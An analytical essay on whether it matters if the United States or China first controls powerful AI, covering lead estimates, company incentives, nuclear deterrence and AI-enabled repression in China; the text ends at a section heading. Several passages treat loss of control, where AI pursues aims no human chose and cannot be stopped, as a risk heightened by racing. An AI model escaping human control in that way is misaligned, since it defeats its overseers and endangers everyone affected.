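# Does it matter whether the United States or China controls powerful AI first, given doubts about American democracy?

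## The claim, the doubt and the terms

For most of a decade, American officials and the heads of American technology companies have argued that the United States must develop the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) before China does. They usually argue that a technology that could decide the world's balance of power is safer with a democracy, where courts and voters can restrain the government, than with a one-party state like China. Reporters for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column called this a rare belief that President Donald Trump shares with his predecessor, Joe Biden. In their summary, America either keeps its early advantage in AI or faces a world that communist China may dominate.

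The doubt is whether American democracy justifies the claim. The United States may not remain a democracy, or it may remain one and not act as people expect a democracy to act. These are separate worries, because a country can hold free elections and still use an overwhelming weapon against foreigners who have no vote in them. The forum post *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, written by a citizen of neither country, puts the doubt bluntly. (CCP is the Chinese Communist Party and USG is the American government.) The post says the best-known advocates of the claim seem to treat American superiority as an axiom, and asks whether anyone has written a justification for it.

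### Powerful AI, and what it means to have it first

*Powerful AI* is AI that does most intellectual work better than the best human experts and can run as many copies at once. The term comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He defined it in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* and repeated the definition in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. The Public Knowledge Project's summary, *Dario Amodei, The Adolescence of Technology*, lists five properties of such AI: it is smarter than top humans in most domains, acts on its own over long periods, uses digital tools, coordinates many copies of itself and works much faster than people.

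Other writers use different terms, and they don't all mean the same thing. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. They reserve "superintelligence" for something far more capable, perhaps as far ahead of humans as humans are of frogs. Amodei's term includes systems that others would divide between these two categories, as Arena Magazine's *Life, Liberty and Superintelligence* points out. The difference affects the argument, because someone who expects superintelligence may expect the losing country's army to become useless, while someone who expects AGI may expect something closer to a large industrial advantage.

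An actor *controls powerful AI first* if it is the first that can direct such AI to its own ends. The actor may be a government, a faction within one, a company or a single person. A *lead* is how many months or years one country's best AI is ahead of the other's. A lead becomes a *decisive advantage* when it is so large that its holder can impose its will and no rival can resist or catch up. *Lock-in* is an arrangement of power or values that the people living under it can no longer change. *Loss of control* means that AI pursues aims no human chose and nobody can stop it. *Racing* means developing AI faster, and with less caution, than one would if no rival were close.

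Leading, racing, having a decisive advantage and lock-in are different things, though people often confuse them. A country can lead without racing, and racing doesn't guarantee a lead. A decisive advantage doesn't have to result in lock-in, since its holder might share it or give it up.

### How the claim developed

In 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, released its New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes the American response. Defence circles took notice at once, and the contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS soon compared the moment to the space race. In 2018 Facebook's head, Mark Zuckerberg, told the Senate that restrictions on technologies like facial recognition would leave Americans behind Chinese competitors. In 2021 the National Security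 Commission on AI, chaired by former Google chief Eric Schmidt, warned that the United States was unprepared and called for a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending.

Much of this early argument was about markets and weapons, but it changed as officials began to take AGI seriously. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips, partly because it believed the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance. After OpenAI released ChatGPT the following month, according to Transformer, the idea spread in Washington that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly, and would give whoever had it first a lasting advantage.

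Most people now know the claim in the form that three 2024 essays gave it. One is *Situational Awareness*, published in June by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argued that a lead of a year or two in superintelligence would bring complete military dominance, and that a dictator who held it could end every historical threat to his own rule. He wrote that he believes in democracy because he does not know what the right values are and would rather trust experiment, competition and the correction of errors. His case therefore does not rest on American values being better. This is the strongest form of the claim. It depends on Americans still being able to find out when they have behaved badly and change course, so evidence that they have behaved badly does not refute it on its own. Kannegieter (2024), an early critic, questioned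 an earlier step in the argument, saying that the assumptions behind the forecast of imminent AGI needed more scrutiny.

In July Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in the Washington Post that the world must choose between AI advanced by the United States and its allies and an authoritarian AI, with "no third option" (Ma, 2024, *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’*). He proposed an American-led coalition with better security, more data centres, rules on exports and new international norms. In October, Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed an "entente" of democracies that would scale up AI quickly, restrict rivals' access to chips, and offer authoritarian countries a share of the benefits if they turned to liberal democracy. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union fell (quoted in Amadori, Behrens and colleagues,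 2025, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*). Before the end of the year, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

The Trump administration kept the idea of an AI race but changed what counts as winning. Its 2025 AI Action Plan opens by stating that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI, and calls for fewer regulatory barriers and faster construction. Yet several of the officials behind this policy did not expect AGI soon. David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, said on his podcast that he would define winning as the whole world consolidating "around the American tech stack", meaning American chips, models and software. A country could win that contest for market share without being the first to control powerful AI. Trump made the claim himself on 14 September 2026, posting "WHOEVER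 WINS AI, WINS!", as CBS News reported in *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026).

In the same post, Trump unintentionally gave a reason for the doubt when he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Scribner (2026), in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*, counted this as his third rejection of calls for AI safety rules in three days. The case for an American lead depends on restraints that work whoever is president. If the president is the only restraint, much of the difference between the two countries depends on the character of their leaders.

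Some supporters of the claim have recognized this difficulty. Aschenbrenner wrote that anyone would find it hard to resist using such power to crush dissent, and that he hoped the wisdom of the American founders would hold. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, Amodei's central demand in early 2026 was that democracies use AI only in ways that do not make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He returned to the subject in June 2026, naming the balance of power as one of five policy areas that AI would force governments to rethink.

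### The companies' interest in the race

Many of the people who warn about China stand to gain if Washington believes them. Transformer's history, which draws on a paper its author wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, lists many examples. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was outspending the United States on AI, and bought a full-page newspaper advertisement urging Trump to win "the AI war"; his company won a Pentagon deal worth $249 million in 2022. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would let China take the lead. In its comments on the administration's Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. Aschenbrenner started an investment fund shortly after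 his essay appeared, and it now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion, mostly in energy, chips and data centres. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the arms-race framing "a critical asset" for American AI firms because it brings them patronage from their own government and possibly from others.

The oldest example, from 2017, is also the most damaging. According to New Yorker reporting that Transformer cites, Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of public money to keep up. One official later concluded that the story was a sales pitch.

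The companies' financial interest in the claim is a good reason to discount what they say on their own authority, especially about how close China is and how much a given regulation would help it, where they have the most money at stake. It is a poor reason to think the claim false, because a company can profit from a belief that is true. Companies also have financial interests on both sides. Nvidia, which sells the chips, calls export controls "misguided", while Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, wants them tighter. If a financial interest were enough to refute a position, both companies would be wrong, and they cannot both be. Transformer grants that some advocates are sincere and have legitimate concerns, and it discloses that its own main funder also backed several of the groups that shaped Biden's policy. Readers can also check what the Chinese government does with surveillance,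 or how an American court treats a president, without relying on a company.

### Who "the United States" and "China" are

The claim refers to each country as a single actor, so it helps to distinguish the state, the regime and the administration. The *state* is the lasting institutions of government, such as the Pentagon in the United States and the ministries under the State Council in China. The *regime* is the set of rules for how people gain power and what they may do with it: in the United States the Constitution and its elections, in China the Communist Party's monopoly on power. The *administration* is the people in office now, Trump and his cabinet or Xi Jinping and the leadership around him. In January 2025 the American administration changed while the state and the regime stayed as they were. If a president lost an election and refused to leave office, the regime would change, but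 the state, including the Pentagon and its weapons, would remain.

The argument that America should control powerful AI first because it is a democracy is about its system of government, but much of the critics' evidence is about one administration. That evidence matters if the administration is changing the system, and matters much less if voters can replace the administration in time. Approving of the current administration is also weak support for the argument, because the next one would inherit any powerful AI the government controls.

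*Accountable government* is government that courts, legislatures, elections or a free press can restrain, and that voters can remove. *Democratic backsliding* is the gradual weakening of those restraints by elected officials. If it goes far enough, it can produce *competitive authoritarianism*, a system in which elections are real but incumbents use the state to tilt them. *Affective polarisation* is dislike and distrust of the other party's supporters, rather than disagreement with their policies. It can affect whether voters would still punish a leader of their own party for breaking the rules.

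Even within one administration, "the United States" can mean several actors who want different things. CBS News reported that in the week of Trump's post, Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk were calling for AI development to slow down, Vice President JD Vance was comparing the companies' wish for regulation to a Trojan horse, and Congress looked unlikely to do much. A few months earlier, according to the conservative site RedState, in *Trump* (2026), the administration had blocked foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models on national-security grounds, after the Pentagon had barred the company from government use. So if Anthropic reached powerful AI first, it is unclear whether "the United States" would control it, and if so, which of these actors would.

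Altman and Aschenbrenner had in mind a coalition of democracies, not just the United States. But Axios noted that Trump's tariffs and his taunts at Canada and Europe had given possible members reasons to hesitate. An argument for such a coalition to lead in AI does not automatically support an American lead.

The term "China" needs the same care. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all spoken of wanting AGI. But the government's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive statement of AI strategy, does not mention AGI, and Transformer found no concerted move by Beijing to centralise computing power, which a state-led attempt to build AGI would require. A Chinese company, the Party as an institution and Xi himself might therefore have different aims, though it is unclear how long they could pursue them separately. One reply to *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* argued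 that the Party's control, though not total, goes much further than that of any Western government. A Chinese company that built AGI first would probably be less able than an American one to keep it to itself.

### For whom it would matter

The question of whether the winner's identity matters has at least three meanings, and people who seem to disagree are sometimes answering different ones.

Which country controls powerful AI first may matter to the citizens of both. For them, the structure of domestic power matters most, that is, whether AI would help their government watch, silence or ignore them. Amodei concedes that Chinese people are the most likely victims of AI-enabled repression by their government.

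The essay *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* uses Amodei's concession against him. It argues that being authoritarian is a fact about a country's internal affairs, and that outsiders should ask whether a country is aggressive. The objection is fair, and it means that a Brazilian or a Kenyan cannot decide which country to prefer just by comparing American and Chinese elections. But the form of government may still matter to outsiders, because a ruler whom nobody at home can restrain may also be harder to restrain abroad.

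Which country controls powerful AI first may also matter to the long-run future. If powerful AI made lock-in possible, the habits of whoever held it could bind people not yet born, so even a modest difference between the two countries would matter a great deal. Another reply in the same forum discussion favored the United States for this reason: Americans will have several chances to change direction before anything becomes permanent, while the Chinese may have none. This is Aschenbrenner's argument about correcting errors, and it depends on whether elections still let Americans change direction.

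### What the claim needs

For the claim to hold in full, four things have to be true:

1. The AI stays under the control of the people who built it or took charge of it.
2. Being ahead has lasting effects, so that the second country cannot simply catch up and cancel them.
3. An American holder and a Chinese holder would use the AI differently, and the American use would be better.
4. Pursuing the lead costs less than it gains.

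Informed people disagree about the first two, even leaving democracy aside. Amadori and colleagues sorted published expert statements into three doctrines. Believers in the "dominance doctrine" expect the first actor with superintelligence to overpower all others, and assume that its operators can keep it under control. Believers in the "extinction doctrine" expect progress at about the same speed but think humanity will lose control of AI, so it makes little difference whose laboratory built it. Believers in the "replacement doctrine" expect AI to take over much human work without giving any country the means to defeat the rest. On this view, a Chinese lead would matter about as much as a lead in another important industry. Only believers in the dominance doctrine can make the full claim, and Amadori and colleagues add that even under that doctrine it is unclear whether the winning state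 could remain internally stable.

Doubts about American democracy mainly affect the third premise, which they can weaken without refuting, because a damaged democracy can still be a better holder of powerful AI than a one-party state. To refute the premise, a critic has to show that the gap between the two would close or be too small to affect what either does with the AI.

The first three premises concern whether it matters who controls powerful AI first, while the fourth concerns whether the United States should hurry. Rendall and colleagues name three dangers of hurrying: a rival may overtake anyway, the contest may set off a war, and haste may lead to loss of control. Advocates reply that a comfortable lead makes caution possible. Aschenbrenner argued that a country with a two-year lead can stop to make its systems safe, but one with a two-month lead cannot. One participant in the forum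 discussion also remarked that nobody decides between AGI in America and AGI in China; a typical decision might mean that China gets there six to twelve months after America instead of three to six.

A person can therefore accept one premise and reject another without contradiction. Someone may be sure that a Chinese lead would be worse and still oppose racing, because haste makes loss of control more likely. Someone else may think American institutions are sound but that it doesn't matter which country leads, because a rival would catch up within a year. Another person may accept every premise for Americans but doubt that the third premise holds for people who live in neither country.

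## How much an early lead would decide

Anyone who claims that it matters which country controls powerful AI first needs a reason to think that the lead would last, or that the leading country could do something with lasting effects before losing it. This is true however healthy American democracy is.

### How a lead could become decisive

The usual argument starts with AI research. Researchers improve AI by thinking of changes, writing code and running experiments on large numbers of chips, and AI already does part of this work. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that models now write most of the code at major AI companies. The more of the research AI does, the faster the country with the best AI can improve it.

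Chips limit how fast AI can improve, because even a brilliant researcher has to test ideas. A country with more chips can run more experiments, and so find more ways to get better AI out of each chip. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, describes this feedback loop and expects it to strengthen as models take over more of the research. A lead in chips would then become a lead in methods, and eventually a lasting lead in AI.

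Suppose the United States is seven months ahead when its AI becomes good enough to make research go five times as fast, and China gets the same speed-up when it reaches that level seven months later. By then, American developers are ahead by 35 months of progress at the old pace. With only a twofold speed-up, they would be ahead by 14 months of such progress. But China is still only seven months behind on the calendar, and in another seven months it will reach the level the Americans have now reached, unless it lacks the chips to keep pace. Such a lead is therefore decisive only if the country that holds it can use it before its rival reaches the same level.

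Amodei expects powerful AI to become the main source of military and economic power. He imagines a country with 100 million AI geniuses assigning 10 million each to military strategy, making drones, and weapons research, among other tasks. He wrote that a contest between such a country and one three years behind could resemble Second World War Marines fighting medieval swordsmen. Three years is longer than the lead Anthropic thinks the United States could have by 2028, so the comparison fits a realistic lead only if AI greatly speeds up its own development.

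Cyberattacks would probably be the first use of an early lead, because they need no factories. Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave to selected partners in April 2026, can find weaknesses in software and combine them into an attack without human help. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Communist Party could have used it to get further into American infrastructure. The partners used it for defence. Firefox's developers, for example, fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. The effects of both attack and defence could outlast the lead, because intruders may keep their access and the fixes remain in place.

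All of this assumes that the leading company and its government work together. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, points out that a few companies have most of the ability to build new models and understand their weaknesses. Governments therefore depend on them. When the Pentagon barred Anthropic from government use, it gave up access to some of the best models in its own country, so a national lead doesn't automatically give the state an advantage.

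### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

In a paper published on 14 May 2026, Anthropic assumes that AI of the kind Amodei describes will exist by 2028. In its preferred scenario, the United States has tightened its controls on chips and stopped Chinese companies from copying American models. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing, so China does not match a model released in 2028 until 2029 or 2030. Democracies use the time to set rules for AI, secure their networks and sell their systems to most of the world.

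In the other scenario, Washington has not closed the gaps in its controls, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China adopts AI faster than the United States does, in its economy and its armed forces. Its hackers get into important networks in most countries, and cheap Chinese data centres spread through poorer markets. The balance of power moves towards China, even though the United States still has the better models.

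Neither country defeats the other in either scenario. Anthropic writes that the word "race" can give "the false impression that there is a finish line", and describes a continuing contest for advantage. Aschenbrenner made a stronger claim, since he expected a lead of a year or two to bring complete military dominance. The idea of a continuing contest is also in tension with the paper's conclusion that decisions made in 2026 will determine the future of transformative AI. If the contest has no end, a country that falls behind can try again unless the research loop makes catching up steadily harder, so the case for urgency depends on that loop.

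The paper doesn't show how it arrived at 12 to 24 months. Its case for a longer lead rests mostly on chips. It cites an outside analysis which estimated that Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, would produce 4% as much computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. These figures compare what two companies make, and leave out the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves and those that Chinese firms get from abroad. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), Colin Kahl of Stanford University estimated that American firms control roughly 70% of the world's AI computing capacity and Chinese firms about 10%. That is a ratio of about seven to one, compared with 25 to one between Nvidia's and Huawei's estimated output in 2026.

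Chinese developers do not lag by years, despite having so much less computing power. Anthropic attributes this to smuggled chips, rented data centres in Southeast Asia and *distillation*, which means training one model on the answers of another. It accuses Chinese laboratories of large-scale distillation through thousands of fraudulent accounts. American security agencies made a similar accusation in September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

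If Anthropic is right, better enforcement could lengthen the American lead, but it is also true that a follower can stay close at a fraction of the leader's cost. That makes it less likely that a lead in computing will grow into a decisive advantage by itself. American companies can make copying harder, but they can't easily prevent it while they sell access to their models.

### The measured gap

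Evaluators usually express the gap between American and Chinese AI in months. They find an American model that performs about as well as the best Chinese one and count the time between the two releases. The research organisation Epoch AI does this with an index that combines many tests of general ability.

The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimates the ability of AI models with a statistical method also used for school examinations. A student's chance of answering a question correctly depends on how far the student's ability exceeds the question's difficulty, and both can be estimated from a table of right and wrong answers. CAISI (2026) applied this method to DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, giving equal weight to cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. In July, CAISI's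 *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) applied a similar method to a newer model from the Beijing company Z.ai.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, has published a narrower comparison, covering only cyber skills, between closed models and *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, reported the results. Epoch AI has also compared open and closed models, on general ability and, in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, on cyber skills. The best open models are mostly Chinese, so these figures are a rough guide to the national gap, but they leave out any Chinese model that its maker keeps closed.

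| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, general ability, since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, five fields, spring 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 and American models, July 2026 | About 6 months overall and 4 in cyber, counting from release dates |
| Import AI, quoting UK AISI | Open and closed models, cyber only, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025 |
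| Epoch AI | Open and closed models, general ability, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Barry | Z.ai's later GLM-5.3 and closed models, cyber only | 6 to 7 months |

Most of these estimates fall between four and eight months. A gap that long can still mean a large difference in ability. On CAISI's scale, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had more than ten times DeepSeek V4's odds of solving a given task.

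Other measures give very different results. In July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, had beaten the leading American models in tests of front-end coding, or building the parts of websites and apps that users see. A week later, a joint government test reported in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 well behind at hacking. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. The Korea Times reported that by September new releases had pushed Kimi K3 from third to ninth place in one general ranking.

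Percentages can mislead too, because how large a gap looks depends on how hard the test is. According to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*, Bloomberg Intelligence found in October that the best Chinese model scored 81.1 on a test called LiveBench, against 83.4 for Anthropic's model. In CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek V4 scored 97% on one mathematics test, against 100% for GPT-5.5, but only 44% against 78% on a programming test that CAISI had never published. The tests DeepSeek itself chose put it only about two months behind.

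The gap may be growing again. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that it could reach nine months as export controls and a crackdown on distillation took effect. For Anthropic's preferred scenario, the controls would have to produce a gap roughly two to three times the average since 2023.

The actual lead could also be longer than the published estimates. CAISI's comparison in the spring covered only publicly released models, and a company that had built powerful AI might use it internally for months before telling anyone.

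### Why the better model may not be enough

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, responded to Anthropic in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in his newsletter ChinAI. He has studied more than ten general-purpose technologies, which change work in most industries, and found that they spread slowly. Electricity, for example, took decades to change armies, and its main effects came through communications, transport and logistics rather than spectacular new weapons.

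Ding argues that organisations have to change before they can use a new technology well. He gives the example of an OpenAI team that built a software product without writing any code by hand. For a time the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's poor work, and they had to redesign their jobs around supervising it. The team began with three people, and an army or a national economy would have far more to change. If those changes take ten years or more, a seven-month lead in inventing the technology should matter much less than how well each country uses it.

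Anthropic had cited the war in Ukraine to claim that a government could field new military AI in weeks, but Ding thinks people have exaggerated the role of AI in drones there. One of his readers objected that he barely considers that AI might improve enormously in a short time. The objection has some force. Ding's history is good evidence about AI that needs close supervision, but AI that outperformed experts at most intellectual work could plan much of the reorganisation itself. Building power stations and factories would still take time, and so would getting officials to trust the AI with weapons.

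The importance of adoption doesn't by itself favour China. Ding argues that China has a "diffusion deficit": its businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate, and its armed forces use civilian technology less efficiently than America's do. He therefore rejects Anthropic's assumption that China would win on adoption if its models were nearly as good as American ones.

Kahl thinks each country may lead in a different part of AI. The United States would keep the best models and most of the computing power, while China spread cheaper systems abroad and put AI into machines and factories. He calls this "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity". In the earlier *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre counted at least five races, including races to bring AI into national security organisations and into the economy. A country could win the race to build the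 best model and lose some of the others.

Kahl's argument is persuasive largely because of China's strength in manufacturing. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, China has about 2 million industrial robots at work. It installed about 295,000 in 2024, nearly nine times as many as the United States. A better AI could design better drones and the machines to make them, but the United States would still need time to build the production lines. If building them took longer than the American lead lasted, China could apply similar designs in a much larger industry. The technology writer Dan Wang, whom the Lowy Institute quotes, believes in AI but doubts that it will give anyone a decisive advantage. He warns that China may do better once computing is no longer the main bottleneck.

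Nuclear weapons are a different kind of obstacle. To impose its will on China by force, the United States would have to stop nearly all of China's several hundred warheads from reaching their targets, because even a few could destroy American cities. A superintelligent AI might be able to find submarines and mobile launchers, intercept missiles or disable the systems that control them. But nobody could fully test such an attack in advance, and a president would have to risk millions of lives on its working the first time. China could also respond before the United States was able to attack this way, by hiding its weapons better or giving its commanders authority to fire sooner.

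Nuclear deterrence protects a country against conquest, but much less against losing markets, secrets or influence. If the United States led in AI, it could gain a great deal in those areas without giving China a reason to use its nuclear weapons.

### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and was the only country with one until the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* uses this short monopoly as evidence that rivals would soon copy powerful AI as well.

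The monopoly brought the United States some large benefits. Japan surrendered within days of the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, although historians disagree about how much the bombs and the Soviet declaration of war each contributed to the decision. After the war, the bomb helped reassure Western Europe while most American soldiers went home.

The atomic monopoly gave the United States much less power over the Soviet Union. In 1946 Washington proposed international control of atomic energy but would give up its own bombs only once inspections were in place, and Moscow refused. The Soviets tightened their control of Eastern Europe, and in February 1948 Communists seized power in Czechoslovakia. That June, Stalin blockaded West Berlin. President Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, though none could carry atomic bombs. He supplied the city by air until Stalin lifted the blockade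 the following May. The monopoly also didn't stop the Soviet bomb project, which had help from spies inside the American one.

One reason is that the United States had few bombs, nine in mid-1946 and about fifty in mid-1948. American planners doubted that these would be enough to stop the Soviet army from overrunning Western Europe. A threat to destroy Moscow over access to Berlin would also have been hard to believe. But American leaders never tried to use the monopoly to its limit, and they rejected proposals for a preventive war, so we can't tell from this case how much a more ruthless government could have extracted. American restraint may explain the outcome as much as the weakness of a technological lead does, although the United States had not shown that restraint when it bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

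The comparison with the atomic bomb fails in several ways, some of which make AI look more decisive. AI can help build its successor, which a bomb could not do. Making more bombs required scarce uranium and plutonium, while a company that has trained a model can run as many copies as its chips allow. A bomb was also useful mainly as a threat of mass destruction, but AI can break into networks or speed up industry every day without starting a war.

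Other differences make an AI lead look weaker. The Soviet Union needed four years to catch up, but Chinese models have recently been only months behind. American companies sell access to their models around the world, so rivals can study how the models behave, whereas the Soviet Union had no such access to American atomic bombs. China also has nuclear weapons to deter an American attack, which the Soviet Union lacked before 1949. The atomic monopoly is therefore poor evidence about AI that rapidly improves itself, but it is a good reason to doubt that a superior weapon is enough to dictate terms to a large country.

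### Decisive, temporary and slight leads

If an early lead were decisive, it would matter enormously who held it, because the rest of the world would depend on that country's intentions and on whatever restraints remained inside its government. For a lead to be decisive, AI would have to make its own development several times faster, and the leading country would have to turn the results into usable power and overcome nuclear deterrence before its rival caught up. Nobody has shown that this would happen or ruled it out, and even a modest chance of it could justify caring a good deal about who is first.

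A lead of a year or two could have effects that outlast it. The leader could repair its own software, plant spyware in foreign networks, sign up allies and customers, and bargain over rules while its position was strongest. Which country led would matter to the extent that the two governments would use that time differently. A government could use AI against its own citizens without being ahead of any foreign rival, and it might need only months to entrench itself, so a country's regime could change permanently during a temporary lead.

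Coming first would matter much less if the lead were only a few months, which is close to what evaluators measured in 2026. Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* argues that when catching up is easy, countries compete mainly to spread their own systems abroad before rivals spread theirs, and that when it is hard, the leading country should put more effort into protecting its chips and know-how. If China can catch up easily, both governments will soon have powerful AI whichever gets it first, and hurrying would mean taking risks for only a short head start. An American lead would also do little to protect Chinese citizens from their own government, which would have powerful AI a few months later.

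## Why a Chinese lead is thought to be worse

Advocates of an American lead usually begin with how the Chinese Communist Party treats its own citizens. In its paper on 2028, Anthropic argued that the need for human enforcers has always limited the reach of authoritarian rule, and that powerful AI may remove that need. Filled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Authoritarian rulers have depended on people willing to watch, arrest and, if necessary, shoot other people.
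2. Powerful AI could do this work instead.
3. The Chinese Communist Party already uses AI for repression, so it would probably use better AI for more of it.
4. Nothing inside the Chinese system could later reverse the result.

If all four are true, powerful AI could make the party's rule permanent, at least in China. There is plenty of evidence about what the party does now, but almost none about AI strong enough to replace a police force.

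### Rulers and their enforcers

In May 1989 China's leaders ordered troops to clear protesters from the centre of Beijing. Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded one of the best-equipped armies near the capital, refused to lead it in. His army went in without him, and a military court later sent him to prison for five years. On the night of 3 June soldiers from several units killed hundreds of people, and by some estimates thousands. In East Germany that October, the authorities in Leipzig had police and soldiers ready but let about 70,000 marchers pass, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later.

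Rulers depend on enforcers, but this restrained the East German party far more than the Chinese one. AI that replaced Chinese soldiers would remove a restraint that failed when people most needed it. The restraint may still matter, because leaders who can't be sure that troops will obey have a reason to give way to some protests. In November 2022 crowds in several Chinese cities demonstrated against Covid lockdowns, and within weeks the government dropped most of its restrictions. The protests weren't the only reason, since the virus was already spreading and the economy was suffering, but a government that didn't fear crowds would have had less reason to lift the restrictions.

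Repression involves finding opponents and using force against them. Software can already do much of the finding. Automating the use of force would take large numbers of robots or drones, and people would still have to build, repair and command them. Those people could refuse, as Xu did, but there would be far fewer of them than there are soldiers and police officers, and the party could watch them more closely. An elected leader could use the same machines, so the risk is not limited to China.

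### Xinjiang

Advocates most often cite Xinjiang, the western region where most of China's Uyghurs live. Anthropic wrote that facial recognition, biometric records and communications monitoring there have enabled repression "at a scale that humans alone could not achieve".

The core of the system is a police database called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines records from checkpoints, cameras, phone searches and home visits and picks out people for investigation. In 2019 Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the phone app that officers used with it. Officers had to investigate people for many kinds of lawful behaviour, such as using too much electricity or avoiding their own front door. According to Chinese government documents leaked the same year, the platform listed 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in one week in June 2017, and officials sent 15,683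 of them to internment camps and arrested 706 more. In 2022 the United Nations human rights office concluded that the detentions may amount to crimes against humanity. The Chinese government calls the camps vocational training centres, describes them as a response to terrorism, and says that everyone in them had graduated by the end of 2019.

These records are strong evidence that the party will use whatever technology it has against a whole people, but weaker evidence that AI replaces enforcers. Adrian Zenz and James Leibold found that Xinjiang's authorities advertised about 90,000 security posts in the year to July 2017. The party also sent more than a million officials to stay with local families. Software chose many of the suspects, often by simple rules, but people still questioned, arrested and guarded them.

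### Police AI and protest

The best measurement of how AI has affected the party's control comes from *AI-tocracy*, a study by four economists (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023). They counted 9,267 protests, demands and threats that news media reported in China between 2014 and 2020. They then matched these by place and date with almost three million government purchasing contracts, including 28,023 between security agencies and facial-recognition companies.

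They first found that unrest led the police to buy AI. When unrest in a prefecture (the level of government below a province) rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much it usually varies, police purchases of facial-recognition AI rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter, and purchases of surveillance cameras rose by about 0.4.

It is harder to tell whether the AI then reduced unrest. Police bought the most AI where they most expected trouble, so a simple comparison could make AI appear to cause protest. To avoid this problem, the economists used rain, thunder, wind and other weather conditions, which partly determine whether people protest but which neither police nor protesters control. On days when there was unrest somewhere in China, local weather helped to predict whether it would also break out in a given place. The economists estimated how much weather favourable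 to protest raised unrest and checked whether the effect was weaker where police already had more AI.

Police AI one standard deviation above the average cut the extra unrest that good protest weather brings by about a quarter, and a similar increase in both AI and cameras cut it by about half. AI bought by hospitals, schools and banks made no detectable difference, so the result doesn't seem to reflect a local government's general interest in technology. Cameras without AI didn't reduce unrest either.

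The size of the effect is uncertain, since the statistical range around the basic estimate runs from almost nothing to nearly half. The test also covers only unrest that responds to the weather. Beraja and colleagues say that AI supplies part of the state's power to coerce, but they warn against concluding that it is the main source of China's political stability.

Their figures on police staffing bear more directly on the argument about enforcers. A year after buying AI, police departments were hiring significantly fewer officers, and a larger share of the new ones worked at desks instead of on patrol. Software from before 2020 was thus already replacing enforcers on a small scale. Xinjiang, where the authorities added both officers and AI, may have been an emergency measure rather than the usual pattern.

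The companies gained as well. Two years after its first police contract from a place with recent unrest, a firm had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of nearly half. Such firms also became three times as likely to start exporting. The party's wish to control people helped to pay for advances in facial recognition, whereas economists used to expect dictatorships to hold back advanced technology because inventors fear the state will seize what they make.

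### Surveillance systems sold abroad

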